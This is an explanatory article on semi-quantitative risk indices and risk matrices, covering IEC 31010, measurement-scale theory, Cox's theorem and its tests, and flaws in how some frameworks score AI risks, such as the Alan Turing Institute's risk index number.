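# Semi-quantitative risk indices and the debate over scoring AI risks

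## What a risk index is and how its scores are combined

A risk index is a number or category that summarises how serious a risk is. An assessor scores the factors that seem to drive the risk, combines the scores with a formula, and compares the result with those for other risks. Lenders use indices to sort borrowers, and engineers use them to decide which possible failure of a machine to fix first. More recently, people have begun to build them for AI risks. An index produces a ranking quickly and with little effort, but the ranking's accuracy depends largely on what the scores stand for and how the formula combines them.

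The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a worldwide standards body, includes risk indices in IEC 31010, its catalogue of risk assessment methods. The current text is the second edition, IEC's *Risk management* (2019), which replaced the 2009 edition. Standards Malaysia adopted this text nationally as *MS IEC 31010:2021* (2021).

### Risk, likelihood, severity and expected harm

The IEC uses "risk" to mean the effects, good or bad, of uncertainty on somebody's objectives. Work on indices mostly uses a narrower meaning. *Summarizing Risk Using Risk Measures and Risk Indices* (MacKenzie, 2015) treats risk as a combination of the probability of an unwanted event and the severity of its consequences.

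Likelihood is the chance of something happening, whether measured, calculated or only judged. Probability expresses that chance as a number between 0 and 1. Both are hard to interpret without a stated period and population. The IEC standard gives the example of a 5% chance that a supplier fails to deliver, which could mean 5% of suppliers or 5% of projects, over an unstated period. Severity is the size of the harm if the event occurs.

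Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If an accident that would kill 1,000 people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the expected harm is one death a year. If an event could have several outcomes, the assessor multiplies each harm by its probability and adds the products. Expected harm is the usual standard for checking an index, but it doesn't distinguish one death every year from 10,000 deaths once in 10,000 years, which many people would not treat alike. The IEC similarly notes that an average can hide unlikely but severe outcomes.

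### Words, bands and measured quantities

A qualitative assessment describes likelihood and severity in categories without numbers, such as "unlikely" or "severe". A quantitative assessment uses numbers whose proportions hold in every context, so a probability of 0.02 is always twice a probability of 0.01. A semi-quantitative assessment uses numbers that stand for ordered categories or broad bands. *Measurements for Information Security* (2020), from the US standards institute NIST, defines these as numbers whose values and meanings do not carry over to other contexts, so a severity of 4 in one organisation may be unrelated to a severity of 4 in another.

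The bands work better with numerical limits. *Semi-quantitative risk characterization*, a chapter on microbes in food from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), gives the example of defining a "low" probability as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year. Without such limits, even people who work with probabilities professionally disagree about what "likely" means, and the severity of an outcome affects how they judge its likelihood. For example, they might describe a 5% chance of diarrhoea as low and a 10% chance of death as high. FAO recommends semi-quantitative scoring when data are too thin for a full mathematical model, or when there are too many risks to model each one. All else equal, it prefers a good quantitative assessment, as stated in its *Quantitative risk characterization*.

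Which arithmetic operations make sense for a set of scores depends on the type of scale. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) classified scales by how one can change their numbers without losing information. The numbers on an ordinal scale show only order, not distance. Stevens's example is the hardness scale for minerals, where one can replace the numbers with any others that preserve the order. A ratio scale, such as length or a count of deaths, has a true zero and meaningful ratios, so one can change only the unit, such as from inches to feet, without losing information.

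On a logarithmic scale, such as the Richter scale for earthquakes, each step multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, often ten. Scores on such a scale are exponents, so adding two scores corresponds to multiplying the quantities they represent.

### The index in IEC 31010

Building an index under the IEC standard begins with an analysis of the system: what the sources of risk are and how harm could follow from them. Historical data help, and so do fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a failure back to its causes. From this the assessor picks the factors that influence the size of the risk, scores each on an ordinal scale, and combines the scores with an equation that tries to represent how the factors relate. In the simplest version the equation is

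index = (product of the factors that raise the risk) / (product of the factors that lower it).

The assessor then validates the index by applying it to a well-understood system and checking whether the results make sense. The IEC expects several rounds of this, with different ways of combining the scores.

The standard gives three examples. A disease risk index combines a person's scores on known risk factors, taking account of how strongly epidemiological studies have tied each factor to the disease. Bush fire ratings compare days by humidity, wind, dryness and fuel load. Lenders score components of a customer's financial stability. These are favourable cases because people fall ill, fires break out and borrowers default often enough to check whether high scores went with bad outcomes.

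The IEC lists ease of use and the ability to combine many factors into one number as strengths of risk indices, but it lists more limitations. The results can be meaningless without good validation, and the evidence needed to validate the scales is often hard to get. Users may mistake the score for a measured quantity and use it in a cost-benefit calculation. Often there is no underlying model to determine whether a factor's scale is linear or logarithmic, or how the factors should be combined, and the IEC calls ratings made without such a model inherently unreliable. For poorly understood systems, the IEC usually prefers an openly qualitative approach, which does not imply more accuracy than ordinal scales can provide.

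In the same clause, the IEC states that mathematical formulae cannot be applied to ordinal scales. This seems inconsistent with the rest of the clause, because an index consists of ordinal scores and an equation.

### What happens when ordinal scores meet a formula

A small example shows why the IEC objects. An index multiplies likelihood by severity and divides the result by the strength of the controls, each scored from 1 to 5. Hazard A is likely but mild, and hazard B is unlikely but severe. With these scores, B ranks first. The five severity points could instead be labelled 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7. On an ordinal scale, these labels are just as good as the old ones because they keep the points in the same order.

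| | Likelihood | Severity | Control | Index | Severity, relabelled | Index, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Hazard B | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

Now A ranks first. Nothing about either hazard has changed, so the original ranking came from the labels.

If one hazard is at least as bad as another on every factor, relabelling cannot rank it lower. Relabelling can change which hazard ranks higher only when each is worse than the other on some factor, but those are the cases that need a formula.

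In *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, Braband (2016) describes a draft IEC standard on the security of industrial control systems that multiplied a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5, divided by 4, and used the result to set how strong a system's protection should be. A threat with scores of 2 and 2 had a product of 4 and required level 0, meaning no protection, while a threat with scores of 1 and 5 had a product of 5 and required level 1. Braband, an engineer at Siemens, asks what "B times C, divided by 4" would mean if the table used letters instead of numbers.

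Risk assessors do arithmetic on ordinal scores nearly all the time and without question, according to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), despite the ban on it. The principle behind the ban, as *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates it, is to use only statistics that still hold when one set of numbers is replaced by an equally legitimate one. But risk assessors have some justification. Stevens did not apply the principle rigidly. He conceded that averaging ordinal data is improper but often fruitful, saw little use in outlawing it, and advised caution about the conclusions. Statisticians also dispute the typology itself. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that its modern users ignore both the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis.

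The dispute matters less for indices than it might seem, because a good predictive record can justify using a formula. Few people would discard an index that predicted house fires well year after year, even if its formula had no theoretical justification. This is presumably why the IEC can forbid the arithmetic and describe the technique in the same clause. An unvalidated index on ordinal scales has neither theory nor a track record to support it, so the relabelling example applies to it in full.

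### Risk matrices

A risk matrix, a close relative of the index, is a grid with likelihood bands along one side and severity bands along the other. Each cell has a priority rating, usually a colour. To rate a risk, the user finds the severity description that fits best, judges how likely that degree of harm is, and reads the rating from the matching cell. An organisation can attach rules to the ratings, for instance that a red risk must go to senior management.

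An index combines any number of factors using a formula, whereas a matrix takes only two, and its designer can fill in the cells by judgement, giving extra weight to severity if that suits the organisation. A matrix is also an index when each cell is the product of its row and column numbers, as in the draft that Braband criticised.

The IEC standard classifies matrices under recording and reporting, and recommends that each point on the two scales should generally represent ten times as much as the one below. It lists speed and clarity as strengths, but also describes several faults. Different people often give the same risk very different ratings, which leaves room for manipulation. The rating also depends on which degree of harm the user chooses for an event that could end in many ways, and on the level of detail, since splitting one risk into ten scenarios gives each scenario a smaller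 likelihood. These faults come from how people use the matrix, but the risk analyst Tony Cox has proved that the matrix itself can misrank risks, even when the inputs are correct.

### Starting from a probability distribution

MacKenzie would instead have the analyst start with a probability distribution over the possible consequences, summarise it as a single number (a "risk measure"), and then convert that number into an index, which may be a score out of 100, a letter or a colour. The risk measure can be the mean, which is the expected harm, or a quantile, which describes the bad end of the distribution, such as the loss that only one case in twenty exceeds. It can also use a disutility function, which gives large harms extra weight to reflect aversion to them. MacKenzie also lists combining scored factors as an option, but objects that this method treats frequency as one more factor and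 so usually skips the distribution.

A manuscript version of the paper, which differs substantially from the published article, gives an example from US transport between 2005 and 2009. Expected deaths per million miles were 0.0037 for airlines, 0.013 for road travel, and 0.67 for air taxis and commuter flights. These convert to scores of 0, 1 and 67 on a linear 100-point index, and 7.5, 8.1 and 9.8 on a logarithmic 10-point index. Both indices rank the risks in the same order, but two of the risks look negligible on the linear index, while all three look similar on the logarithmic one.

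The order can also change. If the analyst adds a tenth of the standard deviation to the mean, airlines rank above roads, because the airline record included crashes with 49 and 50 deaths. The two rankings reflect different attitudes to large accidents, so an index is not necessarily wrong when its ranking differs from one based on expected harm. But an analyst should be able to say which attitude the index reflects, and that is rarely possible with a formula that combines ordinal scores.

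MacKenzie's method has an obvious cost. It needs the distribution, and people often turn to scoring because they do not have one.

### The risk priority number

Engineers have been multiplying scores for a long time in failure modes, effects and criticality analysis, a procedure in which a team lists the ways each part of a system could fail and ranks them. The usual ranking tool is the risk priority number:

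RPN = occurrence × severity × detection.

Each factor ranges from 1 to 10, so the number ranges from 1 to 1,000. Failures that are harder to detect get higher detection scores.

*A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) collects criticisms of the risk priority number. The formula cannot produce 88% of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and its second-highest value is 900. Twenty-four combinations of scores produce 60, so a failure of the worst severity that almost never happens (occurrence 1 × severity 10 × detection 6) gets the same number as a trivial one that happens constantly (10 × 1 × 6). An extra point of severity also has uneven effects, adding 64 to the total when occurrence and detection are both 8 but only 1 when both are 1.

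MacKenzie points out that when severity and frequency have the same score, lowering either by one point reduces the overall score equally, although one reduction might be worth far more in real probabilities and costs. In a typical example with numerical values attached to the scores, Braband found that the underlying risks of two failures with the same overall score could differ by a factor of almost a thousand.

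### Why points on logarithmic scales should be added

Much of the trouble with risk indices comes from multiplying scores that are really exponents. Suppose likelihood scores of 1 to 5 represent yearly probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹, and severity scores of 1 to 5 represent 10 to 10⁵ deaths. Each score then represents a definite quantity, so readers can check the scores against expected harm.

| Likelihood, severity | Yearly probability | Deaths | Expected deaths a year | Points added | Points multiplied |
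|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 3, 3 | 10⁻³ | 10³ | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 1, 5 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁵ | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2, 3 | 10⁻⁴ | 10³ | 0.1 | 5 | 6 |

The first three hazards have the same expected harm. Adding the points gives each a score of 6, while multiplying them puts the middle hazard well ahead of the other two. The error from multiplying is worse in the last row, which scores 6 against the third row's 5 even though its expected harm is a tenth as large. Rating a smaller risk above a larger one is called a rank reversal.

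The reason is the rule for logarithms. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(probability × harm) = log(probability) + log(harm).

If a risk has L likelihood points and S severity points, its probability is 10 to the power L − 6 and its harm is 10 to the power S, so its expected harm is 10 to the power L + S − 6. Adding one point to either score multiplies the expected harm by ten. The product L × S does not correspond to any meaningful quantity. If the actual probabilities and death counts are known, multiplying those gives the expected harm.

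IEC (2018) added alternative ways to calculate the risk priority number to IEC 60812, the standard for failure analysis. Ciani and colleagues describe one that sums the three scores when the scales are logarithmic. The sum can be any whole number from 3 to 30. They object that up to 75 combinations of scores share a sum, three times as many as shared a number under the original calculation. This objection is much weaker if the scales are truly logarithmic with equal steps, because combinations with the same sum then have the same product of underlying quantities and should tie.

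Even when scores are added, the result depends on how the bands are drawn. In practice a point usually covers a range of values, and if each band spans a factor of ten, two hazards with identical scores can differ almost a hundredfold in expected harm. Giving the same rating to risks of very different size is called range compression. Linear bands can be much worse. FAO notes that if probability is divided into five equal bands, 0.1 and 0.000001 fall in the same one.

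Bands also introduce rounding errors. In FAO's example, a higher score means a rarer event. Exposure has a probability of 0.5 and scores 1, and illness after exposure has a probability of 0.003 and scores 3. The scores add up to 4, but the combined probability, 0.0015, belongs in band 3. Band 4 is for rarer events, so the sum underestimates the probability, although FAO describes it as an overestimate. The error is up to one band with two events and can grow over a longer chain.

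The rule also does not apply to totals. To combine the scores for different harms from one event, FAO converts them back into quantities, adds those, and takes the logarithm of the sum. If an event threatens health and also costs money, and each harm scores 7, the combined score is 7.3, not 14.

Finally, each additional point must represent the same factor on both scales. Probability bands can be defined that way, but severity is harder. FAO's severity scale runs from a few days' illness through diarrhoea, hospitalisation and chronic illness to death, and FAO concedes that it is debatable whether each level is ten times worse than the last. Its example scores death at 6 instead of the next number in the sequence, 5, because the step seemed larger, and FAO admits that the ranking is very sensitive to such choices. If the factor between severity levels is unknown, the scores are only ordinal,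 and their sum depends on the numbers chosen as labels, just as their product does.

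## Cox's argument against risk matrices, and the tests of it

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, lists four limitations of risk matrices.

Matrices have poor resolution. According to Cox, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). Many of the remaining pairs tie, and in others the colours rank the two hazards correctly but don't guarantee that the ranking is correct.

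Matrices also produce rank reversals. Krisper, in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example from Cox using a matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency band, so the more severe 10-pound spill gets the higher rating. But the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other.

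Cox also argued that the ratings are a poor guide to spending, since a colour doesn't show what a remedy costs or how much risk it removes. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, defends matrices but gives an example that supports Cox on this point. A leaking pipe in an office kitchen rates as a low risk, but a plumber costs so little that repairing it is probably worthwhile anyway.

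Finally, Cox shares the IEC's concern about subjective inputs, and adds that two users can even give opposite ratings to the same quantitative risk.

### The three axioms and the permitted colouring

Cox then asked what rules a matrix must follow to avoid the worst errors. The analysis defines risk as probability times severity, with both axes starting at zero. A blog post, Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, explains the three axioms:

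- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a line along which probability and severity both rise cannot go from a green cell to a red one without crossing a cell of another colour. A slight worsening therefore cannot turn the lowest rating into the highest.
- Consistent colouring: equal risks should have the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, because the lines joining equal risks are curves that cut across the cells. Cox therefore applies the axiom only to the extremes. A cell is red if it contains risks as high as those in other red cells and none as low as those in any green cell. The reverse rule defines green cells.

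Under weak consistency, a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. Suppose a red cell lies directly above a green one, and their shared edge is at probability p and runs from severity a to a larger severity b. A hazard just above the left end of the edge is red and has a risk of about p × a. A hazard just below the right end is green but has a larger risk, about p × b, which contradicts weak consistency. The same proof works for a vertical edge, with probability and severity swapped.

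Weak consistency also means that no cell in the bottom row or the left column can be red. Every cell in the bottom row extends down to a probability of zero, so it contains risks smaller than some of those in the green corner cell. The same is true of every cell in the left column, which extends down to a severity of zero.

Cox's theorem is that under all three axioms, every cell in the left column and bottom row must be green, and no cell in the second column from the left or the second row from the bottom can be red. A 3×3 matrix with three colours then has only one permitted colouring:

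| Probability | Severity 0 to ⅓ | Severity ⅓ to ⅔ | Severity ⅔ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅔ to 1 | Green | Yellow | Red |
| ⅓ to ⅔ | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0 to ⅓ | Green | Green | Green |

A 4×4 matrix also has only one permitted colouring, and a 5×5 matrix has two.

Even the permitted matrix misranks some hazards. A hazard with severity 1 and probability 0.3 is green, although its risk of 0.3 is higher than the 0.12 of a yellow hazard with 0.35 on both axes. If hazards are equally likely to fall anywhere on the grid, about 43% of random pairs have the same colour. Only red-green pairs, about 12% of the total, are certain to be in the right order.

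Few safety managers would want this matrix, because it gives the lowest priority to a 30% chance of the worst possible outcome. The theorem is therefore as much an argument against linear axes as a guide to colouring a matrix that uses them.

### When the ratings are worse than random

Cox's most striking result concerns hazards whose frequency falls as their severity rises. Take a 2×2 matrix with both axes cut at 0.5. Hazards below 0.5 on both axes get a low rating, those at or above 0.5 on both get a high rating, and mixed cases get a medium rating. Now suppose that every hazard lies on the line

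frequency = 0.75 − severity.

| Severity | Frequency | Rating | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.09 |

The same reversal holds along the whole line. If s is the severity, the risk is

s × (0.75 − s) = 0.1406 − (s − 0.375)²,

to four decimal places. The risk is largest at s = 0.375 and falls away on both sides. Hazards get a low rating when s is between 0.25 and 0.5, which is within 0.125 of the peak, so their risks are all above 0.125. The other hazards all get a medium rating, and their risks are 0.125 or less. Every medium risk on the line is therefore smaller than every low one.

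Anyone who uses this matrix to choose between a medium and a low hazard will always choose wrongly. If the severities are uniform along the line and the user tosses a coin to break ties, the user will pick the larger risk only 28% of the time. Cox calls such a matrix "worse than useless" because tossing a coin for every pair would pick the larger risk 50% of the time.

Whether this happens depends on where the hazards fall relative to the cut-offs, not just on negative correlation. If the line is frequency = 1.25 − severity, the correlation is still perfectly negative, but no hazard gets a low rating and every high risk is larger than every medium one. The matrix therefore ranks any two hazards correctly when their ratings differ.

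### Testing the premises

Some of Cox's results do not depend on defining risk as the product of probability and severity. The proof about shared edges holds for any measure of risk that rises smoothly with both. The worse-than-random example depends more on that definition. If an organisation is so averse to large accidents that it squares severity before multiplying, the hazards at severity 0.6 and 0.4 have almost equal risks, 0.054 and 0.056.

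Starting the axes at zero matters more. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* notes that matrices with numerical bands usually have logarithmic axes, on which lines of equal risk run diagonally across the grid. A logarithmic axis also never reaches zero, so the lowest band can have a lower limit above zero.

Suppose five likelihood bands run from 10⁻⁵ to 1 a year and five severity bands run from 1 to 100,000 deaths, each covering a factor of ten. The bottom-left cell contains risks of 0.00001 to 0.001 expected deaths a year. The bottom-right cell, for rare but very severe events, contains risks of 0.1 to 10. The smallest risk in the bottom-right cell is 100 times the largest in the bottom-left, so the bottom-right cell can be red without violating weak consistency.

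This matrix could be coloured by numbering the bands from 1 to 5, adding the two numbers for each cell, and making totals of up to 3 green and totals of 6 or more red. No green cell would then contain a risk above 0.01 expected deaths a year, and no red cell would contain one below 0.1. Neighbouring cells still overlap, so this matrix can also misrank two hazards, though not if their totals differ by two or more.

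Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, recommended logarithmic axes, arguing that they better separate hazards whose risks differ by large factors. Levine also examined how well matrices with these axes satisfy the earlier rules for building them.

This solution fails if the lowest band extends down to zero, as it does in the UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious risks to the country. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) gives likelihood bands of below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%, and impact levels from minor to catastrophic. A catastrophe with a one-in-a-thousand chance therefore falls in the same cell as one with a one-in-a-billion chance.

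Another problem is that the register measures likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards but over two years for malicious acts. An accident with a constant 2% chance each year has a 9.6% chance over five years and scores 4, while an attack with the same yearly chance has a 4% chance over two years and scores 3. The government chose the shorter period because malicious threats change faster, but a reader comparing the two scores could easily miss that they cover different periods.

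Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, found a similar problem in weather forecasting. The UK Met Office's matrix has yellow cells in its bottom row, where the likelihood band starts at zero. Taken literally, this would mean a permanent yellow warning, since there is always some chance of severe weather. In practice, forecasters require some small positive likelihood before they issue a warning.

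### Negative correlation in real hazards

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for Cox's reversal in real data. They expect negative correlation between frequency and severity to be common, because risk management makes the most harmful events rarer. They rated 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. For frequency, they used Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996, mostly from blood donors. They scored severity from 10 to 100,000, using criteria adapted from the UK's National Health Service. Both scales were logarithmic, and the correlation was −0.81.

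The low band contained risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range, so range compression was severe. But the 12 infections showed no reversal between bands. For example, Epstein-Barr virus, with a risk of 90, got a medium rating, while TT virus, with a risk of 3, got a low rating.

To test for a reversal, Vatanpour and colleagues fitted a curve to the data and generated four hypothetical hazards at frequencies where they had no real ones. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, got medium ratings, although TT virus had a higher risk and a low rating.

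The matrix's colouring seems to have caused this reversal. TT virus is in the highest of six frequency bands and the lowest severity band, so its band numbers add up to 7. The numbers for each of the two hypothetical hazards add up to 6. If the colours had followed these totals, TT virus could not have ranked below either hazard. The study is therefore good evidence of range compression but weak evidence that matrices do worse than chance in practice.

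Negative correlation between severity and probability would remain a problem even with logarithmic axes and better colouring. If hazards that are ten times as severe are also ten times as rare, they all have the same expected harm, and no matrix can usefully rank them. According to Vatanpour and colleagues, Levine concluded that matrices are often uninformative and occasionally misleading for negatively correlated hazards.

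### How the oil industry builds its matrices

JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* summarises Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel's review of risk matrices in the oil and gas industry. They searched a database of petroleum papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. After dropping 120 published before 2000, they kept the 68 that both promoted matrices as best practice and included an example. Removing repeated examples left 30.

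Most of these papers had inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. This is more serious than a theoretical reversal because these papers recommended the method to others.

The reviewers also found that five of the 30 papers gave lower scores to worse risks, while the rest gave them higher scores. This choice should make no difference, but it can change the ranking if users multiply the scores. Suppose hazard A scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity on five-point scales, and hazard B scores 2 and 3. The products are 5 and 6, so B ranks as worse. If both scales are reversed, A scores 5 and 1 and B scores 4 and 3. The products are then 5 and 12, and A ranks as worse because lower scores now mean worse risks. Adding the scores ranks A as worse in both cases.

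Small changes to the bands' limits could also change the ranking considerably. In one example, the top band covered every loss above $20 million, so a $50 billion loss, on the scale of BP's Macondo oil spill, fell in the same band as a loss 2,500 times smaller. The reviewers found no published scientific studies showing that matrices improve risk-management decisions.

### Whether people can read them

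Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues tested how well the public could read matrices in the UK register's format (*How People Understand Risk Matrices*, 2021). According to the UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), both of the register's scales are logarithmic, and each likelihood band is five times the one before. A reader who treats the scores 1 to 5 as equal steps will therefore badly underestimate the differences between risks.

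In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw hypothetical flood risks in one of four formats and answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks. The average score was 7.6 with a standard matrix, 7.2 with a matrix with square cells, 7.8 with a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, and 7.2 with a short text. Only people who saw the matrix with growing cells scored significantly higher than those who saw the text, and the effect was small.

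In the second experiment, Sutherland and colleagues randomised 1,273 people among 12 designs and found a much larger effect from the labels on the scales. People who saw the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 got 10.4 questions right on average, compared with 7.6 for those who saw 1 to 5. The labels up to 625 made it easy to answer questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, but most of the advantage remained when those questions were excluded.

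Colour can also affect decisions. *Which risk should I fix?*, by Sutherland and Protopopescu, describes later experiments in which people favoured actions that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people were the most likely to do so. The researchers recommend avoiding colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

These experiments tested whether people understood ratings, not whether the ratings were correct. The participants were also mostly unfamiliar with matrices and saw only one or two risks at a time. Still, relabelling a scale takes almost no effort, though people got about four in ten comparisons wrong even with the better labels.

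### Repairing, replacing or keeping the matrix

Taggart and Wilke try to repair the matrix because assessing each severity band separately can hide a threat. Suppose a yellow warning requires at least a 10% chance in one band. A forecast that gives 9% each to moderate, severe and extreme rain triggers no warning, while one that gives 11% to moderate rain and nothing to the others triggers a yellow warning. But the first forecast is clearly more threatening, because it gives a 27% chance of at least moderate rain.

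Taggart and Wilke's solution uses nested bands (at least moderate, at least severe, and extreme). The forecaster gives a probability for each band, and the highest warning level among the resulting cells applies. They also provide a way to score the forecasts against what happened, designed to give forecasters their best expected score when they report their actual probabilities. This makes validation possible if there are numerical thresholds and enough events to score.

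Krisper's *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* describes 24 problems, from vague categories to arbitrary thresholds, and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative assessment. The assessor estimates a plausible range for each factor and runs a simulation that draws values from these ranges many times. The simulation produces a curve showing the probability of losses above each size, which the organisation compares with the losses it is willing to accept.

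This method preserves uncertainty that a matrix discards, and it can account for correlations between factors. But Krisper acknowledges that quantitative assessments can also leave out important factors. The ranges may be guesses too, and correct arithmetic does not make them accurate.

Talbot, who promotes risk-assessment software that he helped build, accepts all of Cox's points but considers them minor in practice. He argues that no tool can reliably compare most random pairs of hazards, and that whether a risk is third or fourth on a list rarely matters if it needs attention either way. He expects people to use a matrix alongside precise definitions and an analysis of costs and benefits, and to leave the decision to a manager. In a later reply, Talbot adds that there is little research on benefits such as better discussion, and that multiplying likelihood by consequence makes matrices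 likely to fail.

Talbot's defence is reasonable for a rough first sort, especially when the axes are logarithmic and the colours follow the added scores. It is weaker when the rating itself triggers a decision, such as whether a risk goes to senior management, because a hazard near a boundary can then get the wrong treatment. The Ministry of Defence similarly recommends matrices for an early, coarse sift, but not as the only technique for complex or high-consequence risks.

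## How AI risks are scored in practice

Organisations that score AI risks mostly use matrices and indices from other fields. Some schemes rate a possible harm, such as discrimination by a hiring system, while others rate the AI tool itself. A high score usually leads to closer examination, not a ban, so overrating a minor risk may only waste some effort. Underrating a serious risk is worse because the risk may then never be examined closely.

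### A five-by-five matrix for general-purpose AI

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues risks from general-purpose AI (models for many different tasks, such as large language models) and ways to manage them. Its entries are meant for people drafting safety standards to copy directly. In the entry on risk matrices, the user scores each risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, multiplies the two scores, and prioritizes the risks with the highest products.

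The entry gives example definitions for the lowest and highest levels of both scales. Likelihood 1 means a chance below 1%, and likelihood 5 means a chance above 90%. Severity 1 is a mild inconvenience to the user, and severity 5 is a death, or financial damage of more than $10 million. An organisation would have to define levels 2 to 4 itself, as well as the period that the likelihoods cover.

Even with sensible middle levels, these anchors would produce poor rankings. Suppose a mild inconvenience is equivalent to losing $10. A 95% chance of that inconvenience scores 5 × 1 = 5, and a 0.5% chance of losing $10 million scores 1 × 5 = 5. The expected losses are $9.50 and $50,000. Adding the points wouldn't help, since both risks would then score 6. A severity point represents a much larger factor than a likelihood point. The chance rises 90-fold between the 1% and 90% anchors, while the harm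 rises a millionfold, from $10 to $10 million. The lowest likelihood band also extends down to zero, and the top severity band has no upper limit.

The catalogue includes the Delphi technique, which could supply the likelihoods. Experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. This might make the inputs more accurate but would not change what the points represent.

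Once a risk's ratings have been multiplied to give, say, 15, someone must still decide whether the risk is acceptable. Gipiškis and colleagues call this arguably the hardest step in managing general-purpose AI risks, because it needs moral as well as technical judgement. They argue that under the EU's AI Act, a company's safety team or management should not make the moral judgement alone. They present the matrix as one of many techniques, but they don't recommend when to use it or mention any test of whether its ratings are right.

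### The risk index number

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, proposed a more detailed index to the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation. Its proposal, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022), includes a questionnaire for the team planning an AI system. The team estimates how many people the system would affect if the project grew as hoped. It also judges the likelihood of forty possible harms, such as discrimination or exposure to humiliation. Each harm that could apply gets a risk index number:

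risk index number = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood.

Gravity runs from 1 for minor or moderate harm to 4 for catastrophic harm, and likelihood runs from 1 for unlikely to 4 for very likely. The number of people adds 0.5 points for up to 10,000, 1 for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to a million, and 2 for more than a million. Totals range from 2.5 to 10. A total of up to 5 is low, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high.

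In the proposal's sample report on an AI system, one of the harms is the loss of life or of physical, psychological or moral integrity. Its gravity is 4, the number of people adds 1, and the likelihood is 2 ("possible"), so the index number is 7, which is high. The team must then consult experts and the people affected about whether the risk is tolerable and whether it can be reduced. The highest number for any harm also determines how much work the whole project needs. At 6.5 or above, the Institute recommends comprehensive engagement with the people affected throughout the project, while a moderate result may allow a more targeted approach.

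The first row of the table below is the case from the sample report, with 50,000 as an example number of people. The other rows are hypothetical.

| Harm | Gravity | People | Likelihood | Index number | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, 50,000 people, possible | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 | High |
| Catastrophic, 2 million people, unlikely | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 | High |
| Minor, 2 million people, very likely | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | High |
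| Minor, 200,000 people, very likely | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 6.5 | High |
| Minor, 2 million people, likely | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | Moderate |

An unlikely catastrophe for 2 million people gets the same index number as a very likely minor harm to as many people. But when an unlikely harm has a high index number, the Institute requires the team to check with experts and stakeholders that the probability is in fact low.

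The last two rows contain a rank reversal. If "very likely" means 95% and "likely" means 60%, the expected number of people harmed is 190,000 in the first case and 1.2 million in the second. But the smaller risk gets the higher level and therefore the more demanding recommendations.

This happens even though the Institute cites Cox and Krisper on risk matrices. It follows Levine in adding scores instead of multiplying them because it considers the categories approximately logarithmic. But a point does not represent the same factor on each of its scales. On the scale for people, half a point represents a tenfold increase, so a full point represents a hundredfold increase. Moving from "likely" to "very likely" also adds a full point, but if "likely" means more probable than not, this can at most double the probability.

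The Institute chose the half-points deliberately, to give the number of people less weight than gravity and likelihood. Giving gravity more weight can be defended, since many people would not accept one person's imprisonment to spare thousands a nuisance. Giving likelihood more weight is harder to justify, because doubling either likelihood or the number of people doubles the expected number of people harmed.

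The team also scores gravity for the worst case, but likelihood for harm in general. If a system will probably cause some psychological harm and might very rarely contribute to a death, combining the gravity of the death with the likelihood of any harm overstates the risk. The Institute accepts this bias as a precaution in a preliminary assessment. Of the 64 possible combinations of scores, 32 are rated high or very high.

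The levels are easy to misapply. The Institute's own explanation assigns high risk to a serious harm that is likely and affects up to 10,000 people, but that harm's index number is 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate under the thresholds given just before.

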